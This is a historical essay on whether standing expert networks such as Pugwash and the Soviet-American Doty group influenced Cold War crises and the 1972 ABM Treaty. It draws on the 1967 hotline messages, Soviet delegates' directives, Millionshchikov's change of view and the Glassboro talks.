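# Standing expert networks in crises and sudden negotiations, from Pugwash to the AI dialogues

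## What expert networks are and what they could do in a crisis

A standing expert network is a group of specialists from rival states who meet repeatedly over years, outside official negotiations, and can reach one another directly. The best-known example is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, where scientists from East and West have discussed nuclear weapons since 1957. A smaller Soviet-American group grew out of it in the 1960s, and senior Chinese and Western AI scientists have held similar meetings since 2023. Organisers often hope the relationships will help in a crisis between the governments. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from the Cold War.

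Israeli aircraft attacked Egyptian airfields at about 2 a.m. Washington time on 5 June 1967. At 7:47 a.m. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, sent President Lyndon Johnson a message over the hotline, a telegraph link their governments had opened four years earlier. It reached Washington at 7:59. Kosygin asked whether Johnson was standing by the machine and wrote that the great powers had a duty to stop the fighting. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, read an early version to Johnson over the telephone. Johnson asked what the Russians would want next, and McNamara said he did not know. The Jewish Virtual Library reprints the exchange in *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, a collection of State Department documents on the war.

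Some people on the two sides knew each other. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) recounts that Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, and Anatoly Dobrynin, his Soviet counterpart in Washington, had lunch together in Moscow on 19 May. When the war began, Thompson was in Washington and Dobrynin was in Moscow. Johnson and Kosygin met at Glassboro, New Jersey, two weeks after it ended. Scientists also knew each other through Pugwash, which was ten years old that summer and had twenty-two national groups by the count of Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*. Which of these relationships could have made a difference on 5 June, and how would anyone tell?

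### Kinds of contact

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are official, Track II talks include only non-officials, and Track 1.5 talks are unofficial but include officials. Because people at a Track II meeting don't speak for their governments, they can try out ideas that a serving diplomat could not voice without seeming to commit his government, but they also cannot promise anything on its behalf.

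Pugwash belongs mostly to Track II. Its founders invited scientists as individuals, not as delegates, and at the first meeting they set three objectives: to influence governments, to give scientists a channel of communication, and to educate the public. But the conferences were not entirely unofficial. In the early years the Soviet government hoped to use them to promote its foreign policy, and it tried, with mixed success, to direct its delegation. In the 1960s the national science academy of each host country paid for the conference, and Kraft and colleagues note that national scientific institutions also handled much of the business between Pugwash scientists and their governments.

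A back channel is a private route for messages between governments that bypasses ordinary diplomacy. In Track II, by contrast, participants speak for themselves. A physicist who tells a foreign colleague what he thinks about missiles is taking part in Track II. If his foreign minister has asked him to say it, he is at that moment acting as a back channel, and his colleague may not be able to tell the difference.

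The hotline, formally the Direct Communications Link, is wholly official. The US and Soviet governments agreed on it in June 1963 and opened it on 30 August. It was a text link, never a telephone, and ran by telegraph cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. Simon and Simon explain that text was preferred because a voice conversation might have led to hasty decisions, emotional outbursts or bad translation, whereas a written message gave each leader time to think. The link carries messages quickly but does not help leaders decide what to write or understand the reply.

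The term epistemic community comes from the study of international relations, and it describes a group by what its members believe. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, defines it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. The members share four things:

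- principled beliefs about what is worth doing and why;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem, and so about which policies would lead to which outcomes;
- standards for judging whether a claim in their field is valid;
- a common policy enterprise, that is, a set of problems to which they apply their competence in the conviction that people will be better off for it.

For arms control specialists, these might be the conviction that nuclear war must not happen, a theory of what makes it more likely, a habit of settling technical disputes by calculation, and a programme of negotiated limits on weapons.

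According to Haas, such a group gains influence when leaders do not understand how a problem works and ask people who seem to. The experts interpret the problem for them, and that interpretation lasts if the experts also win posts in ministries and international secretariats. In his account, experts explain physical or social processes and the likely consequences of acting on them, but do not guess at other people's intentions or the chance of a particular event. Johnson was asking McNamara for exactly such a guess. If Haas is right, we should expect an epistemic community to contribute mainly before a crisis, and a different kind of knowledge to matter during one.

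A standing network and an epistemic community can overlap, but either can exist without the other. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces the ideas behind the 1972 treaty on missile defence to an American community of arms control experts. The US government adopted these ideas, which then spread to the Soviet Union. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, stresses that this community was domestic, not transnational. Adler describes it as several factions with enough common ground to stand together against their intellectual and political rivals. Conversely, scientists from two hostile countries may meet every year and still disagree about causes. Cross hypothesizes that more cohesive communities are likely to have more influence, but leaves this for others to test.

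### The nuclear rivalry and the people who decided

A long-range missile can deliver a warhead, the explosive part of a nuclear weapon, to another continent in about half an hour. Deterrence is the policy of preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation, and it works only if the country attacked would still have enough weapons to hit back. Adler cites the American strategist Bernard Brodie, who concluded as early as 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and must from then on be to avert them. Adler also cites Jerome Wiesner, who directed the staff of a major American study of defence policy in the 1950s and came away convinced that no defence could really protect the population in a global nuclear war.

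An anti-ballistic missile, or ABM, is an interceptor meant to destroy incoming warheads. Although it is a defensive weapon, many American scientists came to believe that it would speed up the arms race and make a first strike more tempting. The United States and the Soviet Union limited ABMs by treaty in 1972. The most ambitious claim anyone makes for Pugwash is that contacts between scientists helped bring the treaty about.

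Few people could act on such arguments, and an expert had to be able to reach them. In Moscow the decisions lay with the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party. Little is known about how the Soviet hotline messages were written, but Simon and Simon think that most and perhaps all of them came out of Politburo deliberation, since the leadership was strongly collective and the committee sat throughout the six days of the war. In Washington the president decided, advised by his secretaries of state and defence and his national security staff. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser whom Johnson called back that week, remembered that Secretary of State Dean Rusk did much of the drafting and that Johnson went over every draft with great care. American scientists had a recognised channel through the President's Science Advisory Committee. Soviet scientists depended more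 on personal standing and on the Academy of Sciences, whose heads could speak to the top leaders.

### Four uses of a standing network

Long before a crisis, a network might change what experts believe, so that leaders have better advice when one comes. Showing this requires dated evidence of what an expert thought before and after the meetings, a reason to credit the meetings rather than the expert's reading, a sign that the expert took the new view to somebody with power, and evidence that it changed the decision. Haas's volume addresses the effect on decisions by comparing what policymakers in one country believed at different times, and by comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. This last step is still usually the weakest, because leaders may reach the same policy for their own reasons, and a government may borrow the other side's arguments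 in a negotiation simply because that makes bargaining easier.

A trade policy study by William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis, which Cross summarises, shows another difficulty. It followed a group of experts who persuaded governments to bring services into world trade talks. At first, governments did not speak of services as trade and thought liberalisation risky. Once the experts had convinced them, the experts' influence waned. If arms control followed the same course, the influence of a completely successful network might not be visible in a crisis, because officials would by then regard its ideas as their own.

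Networks can also provide a more modest service by having proposals ready. A crisis can make officials suddenly want agreements they had no time for a month earlier, and they then use whatever somebody has already worked out. The hotline may be an example, since private citizens had urged the idea on American officials from 1958 and the governments signed only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Evidence of such influence would be a text or detailed scheme from before the crisis, a traceable route from its authors to the negotiators, and matching details. A general resemblance proves little, because officials who face the same problem can invent the same answer. And if the idea came from one person writing at home, a network of foreign colleagues may have had nothing to do with it.

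People tend to imagine scientists with friends on the other side carrying messages. To judge whether such a message mattered, one needs papers or testimony from both ends showing who asked the messenger to speak, when the message arrived, whether it reached a decision-maker before he decided, and whether it contained anything he did not already have from official sources. Official channels are the benchmark for speed. On 5 June, Rusk sent a telegram for the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, through the Moscow embassy at 5:25 a.m., and the embassy's confirmation of delivery came back at 9:34. Kosygin's hotline message reached Johnson at 8:15, twenty-eight minutes after it left Moscow, including time for translation. Johnson's answer, published as *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967), crossed in two minutes. After the hotline opened in 1963, a private messenger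 could hardly hope to be faster. He could still be useful if a government wanted to say something it could later disown, but then the recipient had to judge whether he really spoke for anyone.

People who have spent years in one another's company may also be able to explain what an odd phrase means or judge whether a threat sounds serious. A small example comes from the hotline's first day. American operators asked the Moscow operators how to address Kosygin, were told "Comrade Kosygin", and sent the president's first message in that form. The Russians wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them. Dobrynin, who was at the Moscow end, guessed what had happened and later explained it to Thompson, whose recollections appear in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The episode doesn't show that an expert network could help in this way, because both men were career diplomats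 and Thompson heard the explanation only afterwards. No source links the Russians' confusion to any Soviet decision.

That last point sets a harder test for scientists. Evidence that a network helped with interpretation would include an adviser's reading of the other side, based on personal contact and written down before events confirmed or refuted it. It would also have to show that the reading led to a choice, and why the embassy could not have supplied the same reading. Scientists would most likely have something to add in technical matters, such as a weapons test or an accident, where a specialist might recognise what a diplomat would not.

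G. John Ikenberry's study of the British and American economists who helped plan the economic order after the Second World War points to another limit. Haas concludes from it that experts could agree only in areas removed from the "political whirl", and that the distribution of power between states still governed how far policy followed their preferences. Few situations are more political than an international crisis, so experts are more likely to matter before a crisis and in the negotiations after it than during the hours when leaders are exchanging messages.

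### Judging influence

Even with the right kind of evidence, the effect of expert networks is hard to judge because they do not appear at random. Scientists from a closed state can attend conferences abroad only when their government lets them, and a government that lets them often already wants better relations. If an agreement follows, the meetings and the agreement may both be results of the same thaw. The bias can also run the other way. Pugwash began in a bad period, and its organising committee first met in December 1957, just after disarmament talks at the United Nations had broken down. When people turn to unofficial contact because official contact has failed, the contact will coincide with hostility and may look less useful than it was.

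The written record is also thin. Many papers on nuclear weapons remain classified, and Kraft and colleagues add that Pugwash's informality makes its achievements hard to assess. Much of what exists comes from participants or people close to them. On the Soviet side, Simon and Simon warn that the decisive documents may never have existed, and that the leadership sometimes wrote papers for posterity or to justify what it had already done.

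American records are far better, but they are also incomplete. Nobody kept minutes of the meetings where officials drafted the hotline replies. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, recorded his memories of 5 June seventeen months later and could not remember whether he had helped with that morning's press statement. He recalled telephoning the president with the news of war at 4:35 a.m. The State Department's *Editorial Note* puts his call at 4:30, while the Johnson Library's description of Kosygin's cable, *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM*, names Rusk as the caller. The discrepancy matters little in itself, but if sources disagree about a telephone call to the president on one of the best-documented mornings of the decade, one participant's memory of a dinner conversation at a conference is weak support for a claim about why a superpower changed its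 policy.

James Voorhees, a historian of unofficial Soviet-American dialogue whom Kraft and colleagues quote, distinguishes direct influence on a government's policy from indirect influence on the climate of opinion in which officials make it. Kraft and colleagues think that Pugwash arguably achieved the indirect kind and may have achieved the direct kind. They cite the messages that heads of state sent to its conferences, praise from Henry Kissinger and Mikhail Gorbachev, and the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. This is good evidence that politicians respected Pugwash, but much weaker evidence that any of them acted because of it. Influence may also run in a direction that the participants did not intend. Some critics have described Western scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy.

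Finally, the famous cases are famous because something good happened. Cross complains that most research on epistemic communities consists of single case studies, with little comparison between them. Studying only Pugwash and the 1972 treaty can show how influence might work, and perhaps how large it could be, but not how often such meetings lead nowhere. Starting with the best case can reasonably be defended if a few great successes account for most of the good these meetings do, since the size of those successes then matters more than the average. But a funder or government still can't tell from the best case what the next network is likely to achieve.

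Crises in which a network existed but apparently played no part therefore deserve as much attention as the treaty, and 5 June 1967 may be one of them. Johnson looked beyond his own staff that morning, asking for three former high officials, Dean Acheson, George Ball and McGeorge Bundy, and for Clark Clifford, the chairman of his intelligence advisory board. Rostow's account of the day does not mention any scientists.

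## How the argument against missile defence reached Soviet scientists

By June 1967 American and Soviet scientists had been arguing about missile defence for more than three years. They met through an older network. A rich steelmaker had paid for its first meetings, the Soviet Communist Party controlled which Soviet scientists could attend, and many Western officials took the network for a communist front. This history affects how much readers can infer from what a Soviet delegate said at a meeting or wrote home about it.

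### From a manifesto to a meeting

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, was far larger than expected and showered a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone with radioactive fallout. The crew fell ill and one man died. According to Kraft and colleagues, the accident made fallout a worldwide concern and helped start a new wave of opposition to nuclear weapons. One result was a statement that the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote in close cooperation with Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and communist, and read to a packed hall in London on 9 July 1955. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, count nine Nobel Prize winners among the eleven signatories, who included Albert Einstein. The signatories asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully and scientists to "assemble in conference" about the danger.

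The only signatory of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto from the Soviet bloc was a Pole, Leopold Infeld. Russell had sent a draft to one Soviet scientist, the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn. *Party, Peers, Publicity* (Lüscher 2020) traces what happened next using the records of the Soviet Pugwash committee. Skobel'tsyn cleared his reply with the Party leadership. It was cautiously friendly, but he wanted a meeting to edit the final text. The manifesto came out before any Soviet scientist had revised it, which may be why none signed.

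That August the Party leadership nevertheless sent four members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led by Aleksandr Topchiev, to a London conference on the manifesto. Topchiev, a chemist who had joined the Party in 1932, ran much of the Academy's business and often carried messages between its leaders and the Party's. He was the main Soviet figure in Pugwash until his death in 1962.

In October 1956 Topchiev visited Russell in the Welsh village of Chirk. Russell told him that the participants in the planned conference would meet as scientists, not politicians, and would leave disputed political questions alone. He then asked Topchiev what he thought about Hungary, where an uprising had begun two days earlier. By his own record, Topchiev answered that it was hard to give a correct account because he could get no Soviet newspapers there and the English ones contradicted each other.

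The organisers had planned to meet in India in January 1957 but dropped the plan after the Suez crisis. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American who had built the third-largest steel company in the United States, then offered his estate in the fishing village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and paid for the meeting. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries came in July 1957. Eaton also paid for the second and fifth conferences.

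### Moscow's delegates

The Soviet delegation to Nova Scotia had four members, all approved by the Presidium of the Party's Central Committee, as the Politburo was then called. Topchiev, Skobel'tsyn and the biophysicist Aleksandr Kuzin were scientists. Vladimir Pavlichenko came as Topchiev's translator and aide, and also observed the meeting for the KGB. He was still attending the meetings three years later.

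In August 1957 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, pointed out that scientists in many countries were calling for an end to nuclear tests, and proposed using this to support Soviet demands for disarmament. The Central Committee ordered a mass meeting of Soviet scientists and press coverage of Pugwash. Within about a month more than 2,000 scientists and scholars had gathered in Moscow, where a speaker told them that their government shared their view of atomic weapons.

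Before each conference the delegates received written directives. Those for the second, at Lac Beauport in Quebec in spring 1958, ran to twelve pages. The delegates were to open with a statement that tied the recent launch of Sputnik to a choice between peaceful coexistence and nuclear war. They were to treat radiation as a danger of weapons and never of nuclear power. At the third conference, at Kitzbühel in Austria, they were to get the participants to condemn the American and British military operations in the Middle East. At Baden in 1959 they were to insist on a complete end to nuclear tests and dismiss American and British worries about verification.

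Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian-born American physicist who attended, recalled that Soviet delegates always represented their government's positions while Westerners gave their own. He thought this an advantage, because anything said to the Soviet delegates would reach powerful people in Moscow. When Topchiev read out a telegram of welcome from Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, at Kitzbühel, some Western scientists took it as proof that the Soviet group only repeated the government line. Topchiev reported to the Academy that his delegation had talked them out of this view and had presented the telegram as evidence of scientists' influence on the government.

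He had reason to say so at home. Lüscher shows that Soviet participants had to persuade Western colleagues that they could influence Soviet policy, and persuade the Party that they had defended that policy without giving ground. Their written reports are therefore biased towards firmness and quarrels, whereas the conferences' public statements are biased towards harmony. At the sixth conference, in Moscow in 1960, for example, the talks were cordial and constructive according to the official statement, but the Soviet delegates reported arguing with the Americans from the very beginning.

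Little evidence survives of the informal talk at these meetings, such as conversations over dinner, and Lüscher does not claim to know how far the Party's control extended to it. This is a serious gap, because Soviet scientists would have had the most freedom to listen in those conversations.

### Suspicion in the West

Critics called the Western participants naive, or communist stooges. Kraft and Sachse describe leaders so wary of being taken for a Soviet front that they were careful even with the word "peace". British officials at first regarded the conferences as "communist front gatherings" and were still unsure about them in 1959, before they asked John Cockcroft, a senior adviser at the Atomic Energy Authority, to put together a scientifically strong and politically reliable team for Moscow. Later the Foreign Office became so convinced of Pugwash's value that it tried to influence who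 went and what they said.

In the United States, much of the suspicion fell on Eaton, who had befriended Khrushchev and received the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. In *Patronage Impossible*, Sachse (2020) describes how the leaders of Pugwash spent a three-day meeting that June working out how to curb him without making an enemy of a man with such influence in the press. The organisers postponed the Moscow conference twice, first from April because too few suitable Americans had accepted, and then from September because scientists feared being seen in Moscow during a presidential election. Jerome Wiesner, who expected to advise John F. Kennedy if Kennedy won, told an astonished Topchiev that his colleagues "might be attacked at home".

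Topchiev had tried to calm the Americans by telling them how highly the Soviet Union regarded Pugwash, which only alarmed them more. The Soviet members eventually accepted the American conditions that the meetings would be private but not secret, and that nobody would talk to the press without consulting the committee. In September the Americans also publicly distanced themselves from Eaton. Sachse concludes that they were afraid of being denounced in their own country, not of their Soviet colleagues or even the KGB's observers.

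The quiet format attracted people close to government. Wiesner and Walt Rostow both travelled to Moscow before joining Kennedy's staff, and Sachse credits them with the first contact between the coming administration and the Soviet government. Rostow, who had taken part in Pugwash, was in the White House on 5 June 1967.

### The Doty group

The conference finally opened in Moscow on 27 November 1960, with by far the largest Soviet delegation so far. Petrova's *Пагуошская конференция 1960 года в Москве в контексте культурной дипломатии Советского Союза* (2025) treats it as an exercise in cultural diplomacy. The hosts hoped that foreign scientists would see the country's peaceful intentions and describe them at home, and the Soviet delegates' positions fully matched their Party guidelines. This suggests that the conference was unlikely to change anyone's mind.

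A smaller meeting, with only Soviet and American participants, followed the Moscow conference. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born American physicist, had suggested such talks at Lac Beauport in 1958, with ten to fifteen scientists from the two countries discussing disarmament unofficially. Topchiev liked the idea and took it to Khrushchev that June, together with Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic programme, and Efim Slavskii, the minister responsible for it. The Party leadership approved within days, but no meeting took place that year. Szilard tried again amid the crises of 1959 and 1960, and on 31 August 1960 Topchiev wrote that the Academy would be glad to act as host. Kubbig's *Communicators in the Cold War* (1996) dates the proposal to the Moscow conference, but Lüscher's documents show that it was more than two years older and that only the first meeting took place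 in Moscow.

According to Kubbig, some scientists wanted a smaller group because, although the conferences worked well as a forum, affecting policy required closer and more effective ways of working together. The attendance figures make this plausible. By 1962 people from twenty-five countries had attended Pugwash conferences, and by 1967 about 430 scientists had been to at least one. An invitation one year did not guarantee another. A contested technical argument takes several rounds, with time in between to check a calculation or think of a reply, and it goes better when the same people come back. A delegate also has little reason to concede anything in a hall with his own superiors and a KGB officer present.

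Szilard's health soon forced him to hand over his correspondence with Topchiev to Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist. Doty was an unexpected choice, since the Soviet delegates had just named him in their report as one of the Americans who repeatedly provoked disputes in Moscow. He led the American side of the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group (SADS) from 1962 until the project ended in 1975, which is why SADS is usually known as the Doty group.

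The Soviet scientists involved in the group in 1960 included Vasilii Emel'ianov, who chaired the State Committee on the Use of Atomic Energy, and Evgenii Fedorov, a geophysicist who had led the Soviet experts at test ban talks in Geneva. They valued the new channel but worried that the American government and press would obstruct it. Although the group was unofficial, Emel'ianov's government post meant that such contact came close to Track 1.5. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist and vice-president of the Academy, became head of the Soviet Pugwash group in 1964.

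The meetings were confidential and involved only the two countries. Kubbig describes the discussions as only partly scientific. Participants argued in technical terms, with figures and scenarios, about whether a weapon could work and whether anyone should want it. The underlying question was how Americans and Soviets wanted to live with each other, and arguments about that could turn ideological or emotional. Missile defence raised both the technical questions and this underlying one.

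### The case against missile defence

American scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) had to explain why protecting a population against incoming warheads, which sounds harmless, was dangerous. They argued that it would speed up the arms race and strengthen the temptation to strike first. The first problem concerns what specialists call arms race stability, and the second concerns crisis stability.

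An example with invented numbers shows how both parts work. Suppose a country has 2,000 interceptors, each with an 80 per cent chance of destroying the warhead it is aimed at. Suppose also that each shot succeeds or fails independently, the attacker uses no decoys, and the defenders can divide their interceptors evenly among the incoming warheads. A warhead targeted by one interceptor then has a 0.2 chance of surviving. A warhead targeted by two must survive both, so its chance is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04.

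If the rival fires 1,000 warheads, each meets two interceptors and about 40 get through. If the rival fires 2,000, each meets only one and about 400 get through. Doubling the attack multiplies the number of explosions by ten. Above 2,000, the defence has no interceptors left, so every extra warhead gets through.

| Warheads attacking | Interceptors per warhead | Get through if interceptors hit 80% of the time | Get through if they hit 50% of the time |
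|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | almost none | almost none |
| 1,000 | 2 | 40 | 250 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 2,600 | 1 each for 2,000 of them | 1,000 | 1,600 |

The arms race follows from the last row. Before the defence existed, the rival needed 1,000 warheads to put 1,000 on target. With the defence in place, it needs 2,600. It can therefore offset 2,000 interceptors by building 1,600 more warheads, and it spends less than the defender as long as a warhead costs less than 1.25 interceptors.

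It will probably build more than that, because it must decide years in advance without knowing how good the interceptors are. If its planners cautiously assume that the interceptors hit 95 per cent of the time, they need 2,900 warheads to get 1,000 through. If the interceptors turn out to hit only half the time, a full attack would put 1,900 warheads on the defended country, almost twice as many as it faced before it built the defence.

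The crisis half of the argument concerns the top row. Suppose each country has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack could destroy 900 of the other side's. Without ABMs, the attacker still expects 100 warheads in return, which is enough to ruin it, so it has little reason to attack. With 2,000 interceptors, it can aim twenty at each of the 100, and the chance that a given warhead survives all twenty is about one in a hundred trillion. If the attacker had waited and let the rival fire all 1,000, 40 would have arrived. It could hope to escape untouched only by striking first. The rival's leaders can do the same calculation, and in a crisis they would have a reason to launch their missiles before losing them. Each government then has to worry that the other might launch out of fear, even if it had not intended to attack.

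This part of the argument depends on what the interceptors protect. In the example, the first strike destroys 900 warheads, so the victim must either have no ABMs or have placed them around its cities. Interceptors that guarded only missile launchers would instead make a first strike less effective, because more of the victim's weapons would survive to retaliate.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that shots are independent. In practice all the interceptors may rely on the same radars. If there is one chance in ten that the whole system fails, there is one chance in ten that all 100 surviving warheads land, and a cautious leader would not risk his country on those odds. Decoys also help the attacker. If every warhead travels with nine decoys that the defence cannot tell from warheads, 100 warheads look like 1,000 targets and about four get through. An attack with 1,000 warheads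 looks like 10,000 targets, the interceptors can engage only a fifth of them, and about 840 real warheads arrive.

These complications strengthen the case that a defence is futile and weaken the case that it makes a first strike attractive. The two claims are in some tension, but the other side can still have reason to fear a defence that does not work. A defence can be nearly useless against a full attack and still look effective against what remains of a force that has already been hit, and the other side can't safely assume that it will fail.

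### A hard argument to sell

American scientists had worked out this reasoning before they brought it to their Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and in the Doty group. Adler, who traces the reasoning to the American arms control community, compared Pugwash to a switchboard, a place where people make and keep up connections. That comparison fits what happened better than the idea that scientists from both sides found a new solution together.

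Soviet scientists had good reasons to resist the American argument. Their government's official aim was general and complete disarmament, and their delegates had orders to argue for it. The Americans argued from the premise that both sides would keep nuclear weapons and that each should remain able to destroy the other. In the early 1960s, Soviet military planners also still aimed to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, so the warning that ABMs would encourage first strikes carried less weight in Moscow than in Washington.

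The argument against missile defence rested on the idea of a stable balance of terror, which could seem strange. In 1959 Szilard sent Khrushchev, through Topchiev, a paper defending this idea. Topchiev forwarded it to the Central Committee with a note saying that Szilard was in effect asking for nuclear weapons to be made legal, and for a "cynical price list" of cities that each side might destroy. He advised against publishing the paper because a Soviet editor would have had to add a sharp criticism, which would harm relations with a valued participant in Pugwash. He wrote the note for the Central Committee, so it is perhaps weaker evidence of his own view, but he expected his superiors to find the idea repellent. He still passed the paper on to them and kept up the relationship with Szilard.

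### The persuasion of Millionshchikov

Most of the evidence for what happened in 1964 comes from Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who used Soviet archives after they partly opened in the 1990s. His *Unarmed Forces* (1999) is still the fullest study of the Soviet Pugwash group. In January 1964, according to his evidence, Millionshchikov was deeply sceptical of the American case against ABMs. Over the following months he met American scientists informally, away from the main conferences, and later in the year he was noticeably more sympathetic. Two Americans who knew him before and after this change thought the meetings had caused it.

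Von Hippel (1989) summarises that year's conversations in *Arms Control Physics*. The Americans argued that ABMs would not work against a determined adversary and that deploying them would set off a race between defence and offence, and they proposed a treaty to limit ABMs. A Soviet listener could accept the futility claim and this arms race half of the case without accepting American ideas about deterrence or giving up the plan of striking first. He only had to believe that the Americans would build more missiles in response, which they were well placed to tell him.

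This evidence is better than that for most claims about unofficial diplomacy. It covers a named man's opinion at two points less than a year apart, with the meetings in between. But both witnesses had taken part in the American effort to win over Soviet scientists, and people tend to believe that their attempts at persuasion succeeded. The sources also differ about what Millionshchikov believed.

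A further difficulty is that Moscow managed its delegates. A Soviet scientist who attacked the American position in January 1964 may have been following instructions, whatever he thought in private. If he seemed to have changed his mind by the autumn, he may only have felt freer to talk, perhaps because he knew his listeners better. It seems less likely that he softened on orders, since the Soviet Union was developing ABMs and would have had little reason to tell its scientists to speak against them. If he was becoming franker, the informal meetings still mattered, because they drew out an opinion he already held.

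He might have reached the same view at home by reading American journals. Evangelista found that some Soviet citizens, including scientists who never went to Pugwash, turned against ABMs after reading American debates and thinking the matter through. But Evangelista also found that they were unusually independent and critical of Soviet policy, which the head of an official delegation was less likely to be.

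American articles against ABMs generally explained why the systems were bad for the United States, and a Soviet reader might well have concluded that they were good for the Soviet Union. In person, an American could explain why ABMs would be bad for the Soviet Union too. His listener could raise an objection, hear the answer, and judge over several meetings whether the American was sincere. This makes the meetings a plausible cause of Millionshchikov's coming round in 1964, especially as reading seems to have worked mainly for people of a different temperament. He might still have come round eventually without them.

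Before 1957 there had been almost no occasion for such talks. The informal meetings that changed Millionshchikov's attitude grew out of acquaintances made at the Pugwash conferences. These smaller meetings gave participants time to argue, and Evangelista's evidence suggests that the conferences alone would not have provided enough contact.

### Artsimovich and the split of 1967

The other important Soviet convert was Lev Artsimovich, who headed the Soviet nuclear fusion programme. Von Hippel names him and Millionshchikov as senior scientists who, after the 1964 conversations, helped persuade the Soviet government to limit ABMs. Von Hippel, a physicist, was writing twenty-five years later about renewed contacts between American and Soviet colleagues, partly to explain why such contacts were worth having. His statement is good evidence that American arms control scientists regarded Artsimovich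 as an ally, but it does not establish what Artsimovich thought before 1964 or which conversation, if any, changed his mind. The evidence that the meetings converted him is therefore weaker than it is for Millionshchikov. Determining whether the two men influenced their government would require evidence from inside Moscow.

The one well-documented change of mind probably stands for others, since so little record survives of what Soviet scientists thought, and Evangelista identifies at least two important Soviet participants who began as sceptics. Kubbig goes much further. He describes both Pugwash and the Doty group as epistemic communities and says that the Soviet Union adopted an approach to arms control that had been quite alien to it. By Haas's definition, however, members of an epistemic community share beliefs about causes, and in January 1964 the Americans and the head of the Soviet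 group disagreed about what ABMs would cause. If the label fits at all, it fits the later 1960s, after the persuading had been done.

Even then the Soviet side was divided. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting ABMs and a military official in the same delegation argued against him. Political leaders in Moscow learned of the disagreement. Nine years earlier, delegates had travelled with twelve pages of directives. The dispute is firmer evidence than a report of a private change of heart, because it took place at a conference and did not depend on anyone's impression of what a friend believed. It suggests that by 1967 a senior Soviet scientist could oppose ABMs in front of foreigners, even when a military official from his own country disagreed. The official was not persuaded, and in December that year Soviet government officials came to a meeting of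 the Doty group to hear the arguments for themselves.

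## What the scientists contributed to the ABM Treaty

Soviet leaders already knew why Americans opposed missile defence when Soviet officials came to the Doty group's meeting in December 1967. The American secretary of defence had explained it to the Soviet premier in person six months earlier, but had not persuaded him. Crediting scientists with the ABM Treaty of 1972 therefore requires evidence that they did something in Moscow that American officials could not.

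### Kosygin and McNamara at Glassboro

The American government was divided over missile defence. It was due to have spent about $4 billion on research between 1955 and the middle of 1967. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to deploy a system, but Robert McNamara did not. According to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966), he told Johnson that ABMs were one of five major questions in the defence budget that he and the Chiefs had not settled.

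Jerome Wiesner, who had been Kennedy's science adviser, joined the argument the following month. *POTUS ABM Mtg JAN 1967* (1967), the notes of a meeting with Johnson, records his view that an ABM system could not defend the country against Soviet attack. He said that if both countries deployed one, more people would die in a nuclear war, because each side tends to overbuild its offensive forces in response to the other's defence. American scientists could make this case directly to their president, but there is no documented instance of their Soviet colleagues having a comparable opportunity.

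Johnson held back from full deployment and tried to reach an agreement first. British ministers also raised ABMs with Kosygin when he visited London in February 1967, according to notes published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Around March, Kosygin told Johnson he was prepared to hold talks, but nothing followed.

Johnson and Kosygin met at Glassboro on 23 and 25 June. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* later summarized what they said about weapons. On the first morning Johnson asked for a public commitment to talks on ABMs. Kosygin replied that offensive weapons were much more the cause of the world's tension. Over lunch, at Johnson's request, McNamara urged limits on both ABMs and offensive weapons. Kosygin asked what mankind would gain if the two countries agreed to build no ABMs but went on developing offensive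 weapons. (Read's text has "defensive" here, which must be a slip.) McNamara repeated that he meant limits on both.

Kosygin also objected to a speech in which McNamara had pointed out that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones. He saw this as a commercial approach to the problem, and he told Johnson that afternoon that he was still shocked by it. The cost comparison was central to the American case against ABMs, but Kosygin apparently took it as advice to buy the cheaper weapons.

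A photograph caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused" by McNamara's talk and dates the lunch to 25 June. Read's date of 23 June is more likely, because the State Department's memorandum of the 25 June lunch contains no such talk. At that lunch, Johnson asked when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin said that the Americans seemed to want to discuss only defensive systems, although Johnson had told him otherwise two days before. He offered to come back with a delegation of experts, but saw no real possibilities while the Vietnam war went on and the Middle East remained unsettled.

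That summer Ambassador Thompson asked Dobrynin, his Soviet counterpart, why Kosygin kept misunderstanding. Thompson reported the answer to Dean Rusk in a letter dated 4 August (National Security Archive, 1967). Dobrynin thought it had been a mistake for McNamara to make his case in front of so many people. He said the audience had inhibited McNamara, the lunch had broken up before he finished, and he had been much more convincing when he spoke to Dobrynin privately. Dobrynin promised to raise the matter with Kosygin at the end of the month.

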